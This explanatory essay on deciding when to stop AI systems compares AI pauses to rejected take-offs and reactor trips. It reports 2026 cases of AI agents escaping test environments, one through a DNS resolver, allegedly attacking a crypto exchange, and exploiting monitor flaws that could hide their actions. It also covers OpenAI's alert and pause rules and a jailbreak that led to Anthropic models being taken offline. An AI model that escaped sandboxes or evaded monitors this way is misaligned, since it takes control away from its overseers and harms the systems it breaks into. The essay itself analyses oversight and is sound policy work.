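OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren’t new* gives a somewhat higher rate, one rejection in 2,000 take-offs, and puts 90% of rejections below 100 knots. If the same share applies to the American study, crews rejected about 14,300 take-offs above 100 knots. If all 97 cases came from that group, roughly one high-speed rejection in 150 ended badly. Some of those aircraft were already in trouble, so stopping did not always cause the bad outcome. But the FAA, the American aviation regulator, warns that these accidents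 can be far worse than overruns on landing and have sometimes killed people on the ground as well as passengers.

Stopping above V1 can still be right. In 2017 an MD-83 in Michigan could not lift off because its elevator, the tail surface that raises the nose, had jammed. The crew rejected the take-off well above V1 and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, but everyone survived. However, crews have almost no time to decide whether their case is an exception.

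### A threshold that moves

The formula shows why the threshold has to change during the take-off. Suppose that at 60 knots a needless stop does 1 unit of harm, mostly through delay, and that stopping an aircraft that can't fly prevents 1,000 units. The captain should then stop if there is more than a 0.1% chance that the aircraft can't fly. Above V1, a needless stop might do 500 units of harm, and stopping an aircraft that can't fly might prevent only 500, because it will probably run off the runway anyway. That raises the threshold to 50%. These numbers are invented, but any fixed threshold would be too high at the start of the runway or too low at the end.

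The captain alone decides whether to stop, whether the aircraft is moving at 60 knots or 150, because nobody has time for a second opinion. The airline adds care by having the crew work out V1 before the aircraft moves, and a voice calls it out as they reach it. According to the slides, pilots should finish saying "V1" by the time the aircraft reaches that speed, so that nobody decides to stop too late.

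Market rules also change with the time of day. From 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close, a fall of 7% or 13% no longer halts American trading, presumably because there would be too little time to reopen properly. *Stock market circuit breakers* describes the rules for single shares, which also loosen near the end of the day. Trading in a share normally pauses for five minutes if its price moves too far from its recent average, but for the largest companies the permitted range doubles in the last 25 minutes.

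### Which AI systems might have a V1?

No aviation source applies V1 to AI, so these examples are inferences. An AI agent that moves a hospital's records to a new database can stop harmlessly while it is only copying them. Once it starts deleting the old records and redirecting other programs to the new ones, a sudden stop might leave doctors unable to use either database. Stopping an agent while it is installing a security update on thousands of machines, or paying thousands of invoices, could cause similar problems. So could stopping a system that controls something moving, such as a surgical robot in the middle of a cut.

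A pilot who continues a take-off above V1 can still land a few minutes later. An engineer could likewise let the agent reach the next safe point and stop it there. If there is no such point, the company should probably have created one before starting the agent, for instance by keeping the old records until somebody had checked the new ones.

Letting an agent finish also assumes that its intentions aren't the problem. Unlike a burst tyre, an agent may be trying to deceive the person in charge. If the engineer suspects that the agent is deliberately corrupting the records, giving it ten more minutes may be the worst choice, and she should cut it off and have people or a separate program finish the job. She can do this sooner if somebody has already written and tested the steps for taking over.

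Delay can also make stopping less useful. If an agent is copying stolen data to another country, stopping it in the first minute may prevent most of the theft, while stopping it after the last file is copied prevents almost none. The engineer should therefore be most willing to stop the agent early, even though she has the least information then. Pilots follow the same rule when they reject a take-off at low speed because of an odd noise.

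Other AI systems become harder to stop over months, for example when hospital staff lose practice at working without them. A stopping rule written for the first week would then allow a stop too easily. The hospital can slow this change by having staff practise without the software, and the company could review the threshold every few months.

Companies might abuse this, since they have a reason to claim that any system earning them money is always at a delicate stage. V1 is hard to abuse because the crew set it before the take-off and the dangerous stretch lasts only seconds. An AI company could likewise name the delicate stage and set a time limit before the work starts. If the move to the new database should take 20 minutes and is still going after 30, the engineer on duty should stop it, even if the agent reports that it has nearly finished.

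## OpenAI's training pause of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then halted part of its own work, published a rule for stopping faster next time, and restarted in stages. This was the first time it had paused development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

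### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 20 July and moved to shut the agents down. It then stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a restricted way to run code and reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, on the latest models it meant to release.

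On 7 August the company announced another reason to stop. Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the July intrusion, had done so well in tests of hacking skill that OpenAI could not rule out a "Critical" rating. Roughly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Being unable to rule out a rating is a low evidence threshold for a pause. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. This confirmed the model's abilities but did not show that it would have used them.

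These stops were narrow. Smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor its rival Anthropic was stopping. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused part of its training. Since no hospital depends on an unfinished model, a false stop would have harmed OpenAI considerably but almost nobody else. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, and experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the intrusion probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

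### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI published its rule for future stops on 18 August. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators examine what the model did and, where they can, its written reasoning. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, a highest-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alarm is false.

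The default is therefore to stop, so the evidence threshold is low. If "conclusively" means 99% sure that the alarm is false, the teams should pause whenever the chance of real danger is above 1%. By the earlier formula, that is right if a missed stop is at least 99 times as bad as a needless pause. That ratio seems modest when a needless pause loses some hours of training and a missed stop lets an agent break into another company.

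However, this low threshold applies only after the monitoring system has flagged a likely breach. OpenAI's post does not cover what staff should do about a weaker alert, or whether an engineer may pause a run over a worry when no alarm has sounded. The rule therefore does not cover the engineer on night duty with her one-in-200 suspicion.

The authorization threshold is also vague. If the safety team is convinced that an alarm is false and the security team is not, the natural reading is that they have not settled the matter and should pause, so one doubter would be enough to stop the run. But a manager in a hurry could read the sentence differently, and OpenAI has "expected" its staff to pause rather than required them to.

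The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tool use, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. For Astra, it covers all tool use. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run that used tools.

The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it uses to run the models in question. If running them cost $10 million, monitoring would cost about another $2 million, whether or not it found anything. The company has to spend this money to have any evidence, and any false stop would add to the expense.

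The half-hour starts only after an alert, which OpenAI aims to issue within 30 minutes of detection, so an agent might run for an hour after the first sign of trouble. That could be far too long if the agent is copying itself elsewhere. But the company told Axios that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face, so an hour's delay would have mattered little in that case. OpenAI made this estimate when it already knew what to look for, so it probably overstates how well the monitoring would work.

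The August rule had a worse gap. It required staff to stop a training run by default, but the run would apparently have continued if nobody had answered the page, whereas a reactor's trip breakers open by default.

### Restarting in stages

After the two-week pause, OpenAI resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It moved safety research to the more secure environments first. It waited longer to resume larger runs for future versions of Astra, and restarted its large frontier run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, so OpenAI did not restart runs strictly in order of size.

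OpenAI has described the evidence it wanted only in general terms. In August it planned to use the smaller runs to assess how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models do what people intend. In September it wrote that the large run had restarted once new safety and security requirements were in place. Neither post specifies which test results would have allowed or prevented the restart.

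In its September post, OpenAI described a simulation it had built based on the evaluation behind the July intrusion, with forbidden targets that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that customers' versions have, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI used these figures to support releasing Astra and did not connect them to the restart.

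It did not name who approved the restart either. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy for its most capable models, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. The same people may well have decided on the restart, but that process mainly covers model releases. OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

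On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, another agent got out. OpenAI was testing it on an information-search task without internet access. The agent could still reach a DNS resolver, the service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The incident may have had nothing to do with the restarted run, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) pointed out that it exposed a hole in the security OpenAI had just strengthened. OpenAI again stopped running its most capable models.

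This time OpenAI said it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more *red-teaming*, which means attacking its own system to find weaknesses. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

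These conditions were closer to the American rules for restarting a reactor, which also require staff to fix the fault and look for new safety concerns. They were more specific than the August conditions because OpenAI knew exactly which hole the agent had used, but they did not require anyone to explain why the agent had looked for one.

The public heard about the September stop within five days of the escape, but didn't hear about the restart until 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. Outsiders who thought the restart was premature could object only after the models had been training for weeks.

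### Speed, people and proof

Three days before the October restart, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether training should go ahead. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, the kind of thorough, evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admitted it could not yet make one as rigorous as those industries do.

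According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, once the team has made its case, a colleague looks for holes in it and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, and it is unclear whether the October restart went through this procedure.

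| | Pausing under the August rule | Restarting the large run on 28 August | Starting or continuing a run under the September guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Within 30 minutes of the page | About a month after the first pause | No published time limit |
| People | Staff on call from three teams; OpenAI has not specified how many must agree | OpenAI named nobody | Senior reviewers, each with a veto |
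| Proof | None needed beyond the alert, if responders can't show it is false | New security requirements in place, with no published pass mark | A written safety case and a reply to the dissenting report |

On paper, stopping is faster than restarting and requires lower rank and less proof. But the difference in time overstates the difference in caution, because OpenAI spent much of that month building new barriers. Restarting would have taken weeks even if a single junior engineer could have approved it.

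The veto avoids the problem of the objector who stops a system again after every restart, because a run needs every reviewer's consent to begin. But a single reviewer could hold up a safe run indefinitely, and 卜 mentions no committee that could overrule that reviewer, such as American reactors have. In practice the greater danger may be that nobody objects. The reviewers work for the same company, read the same safety case and want the same model finished, so they may well make the same mistake.

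OpenAI treats its customers' agents differently. In July, it described a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. With Astra, a user of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to review the suspicious action before continuing, while a task started through the company's API stops. So no human has to approve the stop, and the customer may be the only one who approves the restart. That seems reasonable for an agent tidying a spreadsheet, but it is harder to defend for an agent with access to a payroll, because the person reviewing the action may not understand it and probably wants the job finished.

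### OpenAI judges its own case

OpenAI builds the models, runs the monitoring, decides whether an alarm is false and approves the restart. METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organizations, reviewed its internal system in a pilot earlier in 2026. Reuters reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Rules about how to respond to alarms can't help with actions that never set one off. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

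Kahn also reports that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to questions about it when he wrote.

To its credit, OpenAI itself disclosed the September escape and paused again, knowing that this would embarrass it. It has also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. The September guidelines would give the board's safety committee access to the safety cases, and auditors enough access to check them. These steps leave a record that somebody could later examine, though they don't make the judgement independent.

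Commercial pressure is the more worrying problem when an alarm goes off. OpenAI pages the research team, among others, and its members may have spent weeks preparing the run. If a researcher has an innocent explanation that is probably right, and a rival is about to release a better model, she has every reason to interpret "conclusively" generously. In *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, and says that its pause hurt it competitively.

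Missed stops also hurt the business, as OpenAI learned in July, but the chief executive is likely to feel that more than a researcher who is trying to save a run with 25 minutes gone. Under the September guidelines, a senior leader answers directly for each run's safety case and for the response to any incident, and safety counts in performance reviews. These rules would help if wrongly dismissing an alarm harmed someone's career more than delaying a model did. A simpler protection would be to let the research team explain what the model was doing and leave the ruling to the safety and security teams.

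OpenAI could also publish how many highest-priority alerts it had, how many led to a pause, and how many dismissed alerts later turned out to be real. A high dismissal rate would not prove that staff were giving in to pressure, since the alerts might be unreliable, but without these numbers outsiders cannot judge whether they were.

### How many alarms are false?

Neither of OpenAI's posts about its new safeguards, in August and September, gives a false-alarm rate. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains that a flag means only that somebody should review the agent's actions, and that the monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate work. *Path to Astra* warned users to expect some needless interruptions, including to long tasks and to work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

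Anthropic has published figures for the opposite mistake, failing to catch an attack. Axios reports that the company ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks by a Claude model. The monitoring missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. Anthropic specially designed the attacks, so they may be harder to spot than ordinary misbehaviour. A company can usually catch more attacks by making its monitors more sensitive, but this also causes more false alarms.

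Even a very accurate monitor can overwhelm the staff who handle its alarms. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, ten of them dangerous, and its monitors raise the highest alarm for nine of those ten and for one in every 10,000 safe sessions. The staff would get about 109 alarms a day, about 100 of them false, or one alarm every 13 minutes. If each took half an hour to resolve, two or more would usually be open at once.

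Even with an 8% chance that an alarm is real, the teams should pause whenever they can't rule out danger. But people who have correctly dismissed eleven alarms will tend to expect the twelfth to be false too. If they paused every doubtful session, researchers would press for less sensitive monitors. OpenAI's several layers of automated investigators should reduce this problem, because most false alarms don't need to reach a person. How much they reduce it depends on the figures that the company has not published.

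### Towards automatic shutdown

OpenAI has told Axios that it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues," and it has since moved partway towards them. Under the September guidelines, a run pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, which closes the gap in the August rule. But a tired responder could still acknowledge an alert and then forget to resolve it.

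In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described further safeguards. The company now trains models without an internet connection, and a run stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research work, staff can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the August timings still apply, noticing a problem and deciding what to do could take 100 times as long as carrying out the stop, so automating the decision would save far more time than speeding up the stop itself.

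Internet access is a good trigger for an automatic stop. An isolated model should never have it, so a detected connection usually means something has gone wrong. Detecting one doesn't require guessing what the model intended or relying on its reasoning, which may not reflect what it is really doing. But someone still has to define what counts as a connection. The agent that escaped in September never opened an ordinary web page, and a detector that ignored DNS lookups would have missed it.

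An automatic stop doesn't depend on staff resisting a deadline or staying awake. But it can't detect that a technician has plugged in the wrong cable, and anyone who learned how to fake a connection could halt a run at will. These faults are tolerable in training because the company loses only time and can restart. People would still have to decide whether to restart, though, and if most stops proved needless, they might start approving restarts as casually as they might otherwise have dismissed alarms.

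## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

The US government stopped two models that Anthropic was already selling, and Anthropic needed the government's permission to bring them back. A few weeks later, OpenAI chose to pause its own unfinished models.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They shared one underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered Fable to everyone, with filters that blocked most hacking requests. Mythos had fewer filters and was available only to selected organizations, which used it for cyber defence.

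On Thursday, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way to get past a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

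Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. The models stayed up, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

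Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and it faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026, carrying Bloomberg's report). Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

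Under the letter, Americans could in principle have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its others running.

### How strong was the evidence?

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find flaws in software, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said this jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was essentially asking the model to read code and fix its flaws.

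Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models found the same flaws. All the models it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. Anthropic stood to benefit from these findings and chose whom to show the report, but it named the models it compared.

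If weaker models gave the same help, stopping Fable prevented almost none of the harm that this technique could do. A better argument for the order was that if one technique got past Fable's filters, another might reach the hacking abilities behind them. A small chance of that could justify a pause of a day or two while testers looked for other techniques, because Anthropic itself had described an earlier Mythos model as too dangerous to release broadly.

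The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took roughly this position in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. He thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down and that the White House should get some deference when it asserts an emergency, but he also concluded that there had been no real jailbreak. Eighteen days is harder to defend than two, because the testing should have settled much of the doubt well before then.

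Officials may have known more than they said. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations. If the suspicion was sound, the order was much better justified than it looks.

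Even then, the order fitted the danger badly. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could. The organizations with access to Mythos already had the version with fewer filters, so a way around Fable's filters was no reason to stop Mythos. A separate worry may explain why the order included Mythos. Some weeks before, the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign telecoms company, which it said had ties to the Chinese Communist Party, could use Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic had withdrawn the access without needing the threat.

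### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The department lifted the remaining controls on the evening of 30 June, and users regained access to Fable from 1 July.

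The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That makes sense if officials could control the risk from Mythos by choosing who used it, whereas controlling the risk from Fable required filters that worked against any user.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and blocked requests go to an older model. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than the earlier safeguards did, which made Fable slightly less useful when it returned. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the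 order, though strong safeguards can still have a gap.

| | Stop, 12 June | Partial restart, 26 June | Full restart, 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | The commerce secretary | The commerce secretary | The commerce secretary |
| Time taken | About a day from Amazon's call | 14 days from the order | 18 days from the order |
| Known evidence | Amazon's report and other companies' complaints | Lutnick's finding that safeguards were adequate for the listed users | A new classifier and CAISI's tests |
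| What Anthropic promised | Nothing | To work with the government on protocols, standards and releases | To look for security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards |

One official's signature was enough either to stop or to restart the models, so the authorization threshold was the same for both. The evidence and work involved differed enormously. They also differ after a reactor trip, but a reactor's owner can read the conditions for restarting in advance. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what his conditions were and who in the administration would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). One of them, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the following month.

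Besides a repair, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to major new models, share information about jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research. It described these commitments as partly a continuation of earlier work and partly its own proposals. It may well have wanted them, but it would have found it hard to refuse while its best product was offline. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That wording implies a licensing authority, which Congress had not created.

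The order also made it harder to find out whether stopping the models was necessary. It shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, who Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out could include researchers needed to fix the problem. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

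### What the outage cost

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. They had it for three days, then lost it for more than 18. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using it. Most users could presumably go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which had been one of Anthropic's best public models until that week, but some could not switch automatically. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that software set to use the newest model might stop working.

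The best-documented claim of serious harm comes from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds tools for lawyers. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government, calling the damage "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and arguing that it could never win back competitive ground lost during the suspension. A plaintiff seeking an injunction normally has to allege irreparable harm, so the wording is weak evidence of how much the company lost. The argument is still reasonable, because regaining access in July would not bring back any customers lost to rivals in June.

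Nobody appears to have published a figure for any revenue Anthropic lost because of the June order. The company warns of "material revenue losses" in its IPO prospectus, but that phrase refers to its dispute with the Pentagon in February, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus lists the June order separately, as something that could happen again. It also shows rapidly growing sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026).

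Several predictions made during the outage were gloomier than what followed. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), expected a "chilling effect" on research and thought foreign customers might switch to suppliers in their own countries. He also expected the two sides to reconcile within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. While the ban lasted, the forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78% in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), but kept its central forecast at mid-December 2026. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November. The order doesn't seem to have delayed the sale, though nobody can know what price the shares would have fetched without it.

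Foreign governments' confidence may not have recovered. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug infrastructure they control, and several European politicians called for home-grown AI. At the partial restart, European officials were still frustrated that Washington had given them no date for their own access. How much these calls will increase spending on European models is unknown. Even after the order was lifted, foreign governments knew that the US could issue one, and Lutnick had kept the right to change his mind.

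### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department has often used such letters to control chip sales to China. It had never used one so broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

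Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two main difficulties with the order. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied it to every foreigner. It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but a person who asks Fable a question receives an answer and never sees the weights or source code. In 2016 the department said that potential access alone does not release a technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

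The government could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on huge numbers of its answers, a practice Anthropic has complained about. The essay responds with the older case of finished programs. Engineers can laboriously work back from a finished program to its source code, yet giving the program to a foreigner in the US does not count as an export under the same rule.

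Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the department. The rules define technology to include information necessary for using controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks, so a dangerous answer might itself be an export. That argument covers only particular answers, and he thought that to ban all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was in dispute. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

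Anthropic called the June order a misunderstanding, but it complied and did not sue. It said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments under a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, based on outside assessments and protected against political favouritism. The company therefore objected to the procedure and the evidence.

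### Was it retaliation?

Anthropic was already fighting the administration. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes, because it wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk. When the June order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said events were proving him right to have thrown Anthropic out of the building. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against one company or extreme hawkishness, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

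In August a federal district court ruled that the government's actions in the Pentagon dispute were retaliatory. But a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Neither ruling concerned the June order.

Other facts suggest that retaliation was not the whole explanation. The complaint came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and other companies backed it. Officials first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily. Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, while a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.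 OpenAI was treated more gently, since it received a request before release and Anthropic received an order afterward, but Anthropic was not the only company whose models officials tried to restrict. If the administration had mainly wanted to punish Anthropic, it could have kept Fable offline until the company was due to sell its shares.

Most likely, officials really were worried, and months of hostility made them quicker to issue the order and less willing to believe Anthropic's explanation. Axios's sources on the government's side put much of the blame on the company's dismissive manner. One of them suggested that if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak, a change of attitude might be enough. A company's attitude is a strange basis for deciding whether to stop an AI system. Without a published standard for the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether an order is justified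 or vindictive, and a company can't know whether it needs to fix its model or change its attitude.

An official who can stop a model can also pressure companies by threatening to stop one. Someone familiar with the June dispute told Axios that, because of it, companies ultimately "will not screw with the White House". The threat was especially powerful that month because Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares.

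### Could a rival trigger a shutdown on purpose?

None of these writers argues that Amazon reported the jailbreak to damage Anthropic, and there is no good evidence of that motive. Amazon also stood to lose from the outage because it supplies Anthropic with computing. One unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its views on the model. But it is fair to infer from the episode that a rival company or a hostile state could now gain by finding a bypass and reporting it.

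There is almost always another bypass to find. Anthropic suspects that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and says that narrow ones work against every safeguard the industry uses. If 200 people each have an independent 1% chance of finding a minor bypass in a given month, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will. If any bypass justified a stop, almost every model would be offline, and anyone who reported a bypass could choose when a model was stopped. An attacker could stop a model with a convincing phone call to a nervous official, without stealing an engineer's login as in the earlier example.

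Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI developers from being open with officials. Anthropic instead invited researchers to submit bypasses through a public programme, but it had just promised the government more cooperation. A company in a weaker position might prefer not to look for bypasses.

A standard for rating how serious a bypass is would help, and Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure. The drafters have their own interests, since Microsoft and Google sell competing AI products, and the standard would not bind the government.

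The first measure is still a good defence against malicious reports, because officials can check it quickly. They could have run Amazon's prompts on a few other public models on Friday morning, before anybody sent a letter. A hostile state that found a dangerous bypass would probably keep it secret and use it, so bypasses reported just to get a model shut down are more likely to be trivial, the kind that a comparison with other models would expose.

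## How recoverable each kind of AI stop is

How recoverable an AI stop is depends heavily on the kind of stop. An AI company can suspend one customer's account, and in an extreme case a government might try to cut the power to a whole data centre. People can undo both, but reopening the account may take a minute, while the power cut might leave dozens of uninvolved firms repairing their systems for days.

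### From one account to the power grid

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, describes six levels of response to an out-of-control AI system. At the first level, the developer or the *deployer* (the firm that runs the system) notices the problem. At the second, somebody voluntarily disconnects the system or revokes its *credentials*, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other computers. At the third, the developer shuts down the model, and at the fourth, the operator shuts down the data centre. At the fifth, the authorities compel network companies to cut the data centre off from the internet, and at the sixth, they cut it off from the electricity grid.

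The table leaves out the lowest rung, which stops nothing, and adds the suspension of a single account.

| Stop | Who can carry it out | How fast | Who else it affects | How people undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one account | The developer or a cloud provider | Seconds | People who rely on that customer | Reopen the account |
| Revoke credentials | The developer, a cloud provider or whoever issued them | Minutes, for the credentials they know about | Legitimate programs that use the same keys | Issue new keys and update each program |
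| Withdraw a model | The developer | Minutes to hours | All the model's customers | Switch it back on |
| Shut a data centre | Its operator | Minutes if the operator is willing, much longer if a court must order it | Every other firm with machines there | Restart the machines and repair interrupted work |
| Disconnect its networks | Several network companies | Hours or more | Everyone who uses services in the building | Reconnect the lines |
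| Cut grid power | The utility or grid operator | Seconds technically, but no quick legal route | The other firms, and possibly the grid | Reconnect gradually |

The speeds are rough estimates, because hardly anyone has tried the last three stops on a misbehaving AI system. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models less than five hours after receiving the government's letter, and it probably spent much of that time deciding how to comply.

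A higher rung doesn't always affect more people. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that each level of an AI system offers both precise and blunt stops. A data centre's staff can disconnect one chip or the whole building, and a network company can block one address or many. Disconnecting one chip affects far fewer people than withdrawing a popular model. The Brown ladder probably puts the compelled network cut so high because it requires many private companies to cooperate, and any line they miss could keep the agent online.

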